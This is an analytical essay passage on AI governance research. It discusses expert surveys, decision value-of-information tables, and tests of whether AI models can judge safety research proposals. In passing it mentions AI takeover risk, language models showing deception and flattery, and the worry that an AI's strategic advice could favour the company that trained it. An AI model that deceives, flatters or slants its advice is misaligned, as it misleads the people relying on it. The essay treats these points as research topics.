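Muehlhauser proposed strict requirements for information security and safety testing, and funding for research on alignment, how models work, and how to defend computer systems. He wanted companies to report AI incidents, and wanted the law to clarify when developers are liable for harm. He also suggested protecting companies from antitrust law when they collaborate on safety, and finding ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He made these proposals despite his view that the United States generally over-regulates and that most people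 underrate the benefits of rapid innovation.

The list turned out to be a good guide to later debates. The SAFE AI Act combines testing with liability, the antitrust idea addresses a legal obstacle to companies slowing down together, and a rapid shutdown of computing clusters is close to MIRI's off switch. It is some evidence for a measure when both a grantmaker worried about over-regulation and a team that wants a worldwide halt propose it, though they had been reading many of the same people.

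It is harder to say how much of this clarity came from research. In 2021 Muehlhauser expected some of it to come from watching events, and between his two statements ChatGPT came out and companies began to race in public. A funder could learn a lot from those events without commissioning any research. The list also doesn't show whether any of the 12 policies would help or do harm. For example, mandatory testing could still make companies less careful if they came to rely on the government's evaluators.

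### Asking people in the field

Surveys can show whether experts agree and, sometimes, why they don't. In the 2022 survey, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities asked people who know about AI governance to describe their theory of victory, say how they would feel about funding for each listed intermediate goal, and suggest other goals. It also asked how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was and when they expected transformative AI. Researchers can use these answers to check whether people support a goal because they expect transformative AI soon or because they have a particular plan in mind.

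The researchers collected the replies in October and November 2022 and announced the results the following March. ChatGPT came out in between and changed the public debate, so the results reflected opinions from before its release.

At first, anyone who wanted to read the results had to request access to the folder, and one reader asked why the announcement didn't include a summary. In July 2023 the researchers opened the folder to everyone with the link, saying that they now saw the risks and benefits differently and had reached the limit on how many people they could add individually. They still ask readers to follow a policy on what they share with others. This caution is understandable because the document records which policies influential people would like funded, but it makes the results harder for critics to discuss.

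#### The 2026 survey

A more recent survey, from February 2026, covers attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers asked about risks, dates and priorities, and 59 attendees agreed to have their answers published.

The survey respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They agreed more closely on when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing was 2033, and half of the respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036.

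The respondents agreed most about people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources to go to preventing it. On average, respondents favored slightly fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2, much less, to +2, much more). Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

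A search for strategic clarity should produce results like this one, which points to a possible crux. If the two groups disagree about misalignment because they disagree about dates, better evidence on dates should reduce both disagreements. But the survey can't show that this is the reason. People who spend time together may pick up both opinions from each other, and new evidence about dates would then change only their opinion about dates.

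Respondents were asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Their top choices were advocacy, policy work, corporate campaigns and relations between China and the United States, and only 15% chose technical safety research. They were ranking uses of money, so technical research could have ranked low because it already had plenty, not because they thought it was harmful. One respondent complained that the options left out a pause in AI development, which they would have rated "much more".

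#### Who was in the room

Critics objected mainly to the choice of people. One researcher said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by central figures in that group, polled them, and then presented the result as what leaders in AI safety think. The critic estimated that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser conceded the point about selection but thought the essays had less influence than the critic suggested, because attendees had voted on which essays to feature and many had probably answered the survey before reading any.

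Another critic named five schools of thought that fit poorly into the group, including MIRI's, the campaign to pause AI, and academic machine learning. An attendee thought that about half of these were decently represented. The critic also objected that such a large meeting mixes a few original thinkers with many other people and averages them all together as "leaders".

Survey answers can depend heavily on who is surveyed. A 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to do all human work. About half of the answers fell between roughly 2045 and some date after 2120. The 2023 and 2026 surveys used different definitions, and AI has advanced so fast since 2023 that the older answers are not a better guide. But a reader who saw only the 2026 survey would think informed people disagreed by about five years.

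The question's wording was also a problem. When asked whether a field should get more or less "on the current margin", some people may have imagined a bigger budget for everything, and others a fixed budget to divide up. Under a fixed budget, wanting more for one field means wanting less for another, which could partly explain the slight lean against work on misaligned AI.

Funders who follow such a survey could also bias the next one. If they move money towards the fields that attendees favoured, more people will work in those fields, and some of them will be at the next meeting. The next survey would then show stronger agreement even if nobody had learned anything about which goals are good.

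### What an answer is worth

Research takes money and time, so it helps to know how much an answer could improve a decision. In the invented table, when there is a 50% chance that rivals would join a slowdown, knowing in advance whether they would join raises the expected result from 1.5 points to 3.5. This 2-point gain is larger than the whole benefit of monitoring.

The value of learning whether rivals would join depends on how uncertain the government is beforehand. If *p* is the chance that they would, learning the answer is worth 4*p* points when *p* is below 5/9 and 5 × (1 − *p*) points when it is above. The value peaks at about 2.2 points when *p* is 5/9, where the slowdown and monitoring are equally good, and is 0.4 points when *p* is 10%.

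Someone who can't settle on a value for *p* can still use this. If *p* could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, the government can't rank the slowdown against monitoring. But learning the answer first is worth between 3 and 4.5 points and beats both options at every value in that range. So research can be clearly worth doing even when none of the actions it would inform is clearly best. This assumes that the table is complete and that the research is free, correct, prompt and believed.

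Real research is sometimes wrong. The next table keeps *p* at 50% and varies how often a study gives the right answer, assuming the study is equally accurate whichever answer is right.

| How often the study is right | Expected result (points) | Gain over deciding now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.05 | 1.55 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 55% | 1.5 | 0 |

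A study that is right 55% of the time is worthless here because the government would choose monitoring whatever the study found. Even if it reported that rivals were willing, the chance that they were would stay just below the 56% needed to justify a slowdown.

#### Late, ignored or misused

If the study is always right but takes two years, and by then a slowdown with willing rivals would gain only 3 points instead of 6, the expected result is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 points. The study then adds half a point, a quarter of what it would have added on time. A study that is both late and right only 80% of the time adds nothing, though it would add something with either fault alone. Even if it reported willing rivals, a slowdown would be worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 points and monitoring 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the government would choose monitoring whatever the study reported.

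Officials may also ignore a correct and timely answer. If they act on it only a quarter of the time, the gain falls from 2 points to 0.5. Muehlhauser's experience with private research suggests that even a quarter may be too high, at least when the answer is unwelcome. He considered work useful if it was probably correct, convincing to others, and thorough enough to guide action. A correct answer is of little use unless it convinces others, so a researcher might do more good by working from the start with someone who expects the opposite result.

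On average, information can't make things worse for a single careful decision-maker who is free to disregard it, but it can when other people see the research or react to it. If rivals know that a government will slow down when they seem willing to join, they have a reason to seem willing even if they aren't, which makes the study less accurate. The study might also offend them. In the invented example, the government would have done better not to ask only if asking cut the chance that rivals join from 50% to below 10%. Most research probably wouldn't have that large an effect, but a leaked government paper on how to exploit a rival's slowdown might.

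Muehlhauser mentioned the dangers of publication as one reason some strategic questions are hard to delegate to outsiders, though he thought they explained only a minority of cases. Selective quotation is probably a more common kind of misuse. For example, a company that wanted to cut its alignment team could quote the 2026 survey's −0.14 without mentioning that respondents who expected AGI soon leaned the other way.

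### Can AI do the judging?

If too few people can judge which goals are worthwhile, AI systems might take over some of the work. They are already good at safety research when the goal is fixed and progress is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

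In that experiment, public benchmarks defined success, but somebody still had to decide that those ten faults were worth fixing. The pseudonymous frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that AI can take over tasks with a numerical score, which would free human researchers to decide which scores matter and why. Choosing an intermediate goal is much more like deciding which scores matter than like improving a score.

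*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a small part of that kind of judgement, the ability to tell a good proposal for safety research from a weaker one.

1. They had a Claude model write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
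3. To make the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. This left 92 pairs.
4. They asked AI models which proposal in each pair was better, and counted how often the models agreed with that researcher.

Other researchers would have agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored 41%. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a difference of several points between two models may be luck, but being good at other tasks evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement of proposals.

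Some of the models' mistakes were rather basic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on the affected pairs by 17 points. Seeing examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models, but models often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular person liked.

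A related test suggests that models are better at identifying what researchers work on than at working out how to do it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the fields' tasks and general methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers later used. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI saw the largest gap between the AI and human ones in their chances of success. They rated the most original AI proposals worst, so the models weren't simply finding opportunities that people had missed.

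#### What the human scores show

The researchers' disagreement in TASTE may matter more for strategic clarity than the models' scores do. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, and it reached 68% only among judgements that people felt strongly confident about. The proposals were for experiments that a small team could run in a few months, which are far easier to judge than an export control or a treaty.

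The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. With a week for each proposal, the researchers might agree more, but they might also find better reasons to disagree, as the veterans Muehlhauser talked to seem to have done over hundreds of hours.

The test also measures agreement with ten researchers rather than correctness, so a model with better judgement than all of them would lose points wherever they were wrong. Nobody can yet check whether the preferred proposals would have done more for safety, because Baig and colleagues did not have anyone carry them out. Somebody could eventually do this for experiments, but for a goal such as slowing the spread of advanced chips, it would require comparing a world that pursued the goal with one that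 did not.

This makes it risky to rely on AI for strategic advice even if its scores improve. People can use an AI system they don't fully trust when a benchmark can show whether its fix works. But an AI's advice on national strategy could be mistaken, or could favour the company that trained it, and might still persuade people. Models can already do useful work on smaller questions, such as forecasting whether a law will pass or searching for ways a policy might backfire, as long as someone can check each answer.

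Building a version of TASTE for intermediate goals would be a reasonable next step, but it would face Muehlhauser's problem. The designers would need pairs of goals on which experienced people confidently agree. They could probably find some, such as better versus worse security at AI companies. But they couldn't grade models on whether faster or slower AI progress is better, because they would have no agreed answer to use.
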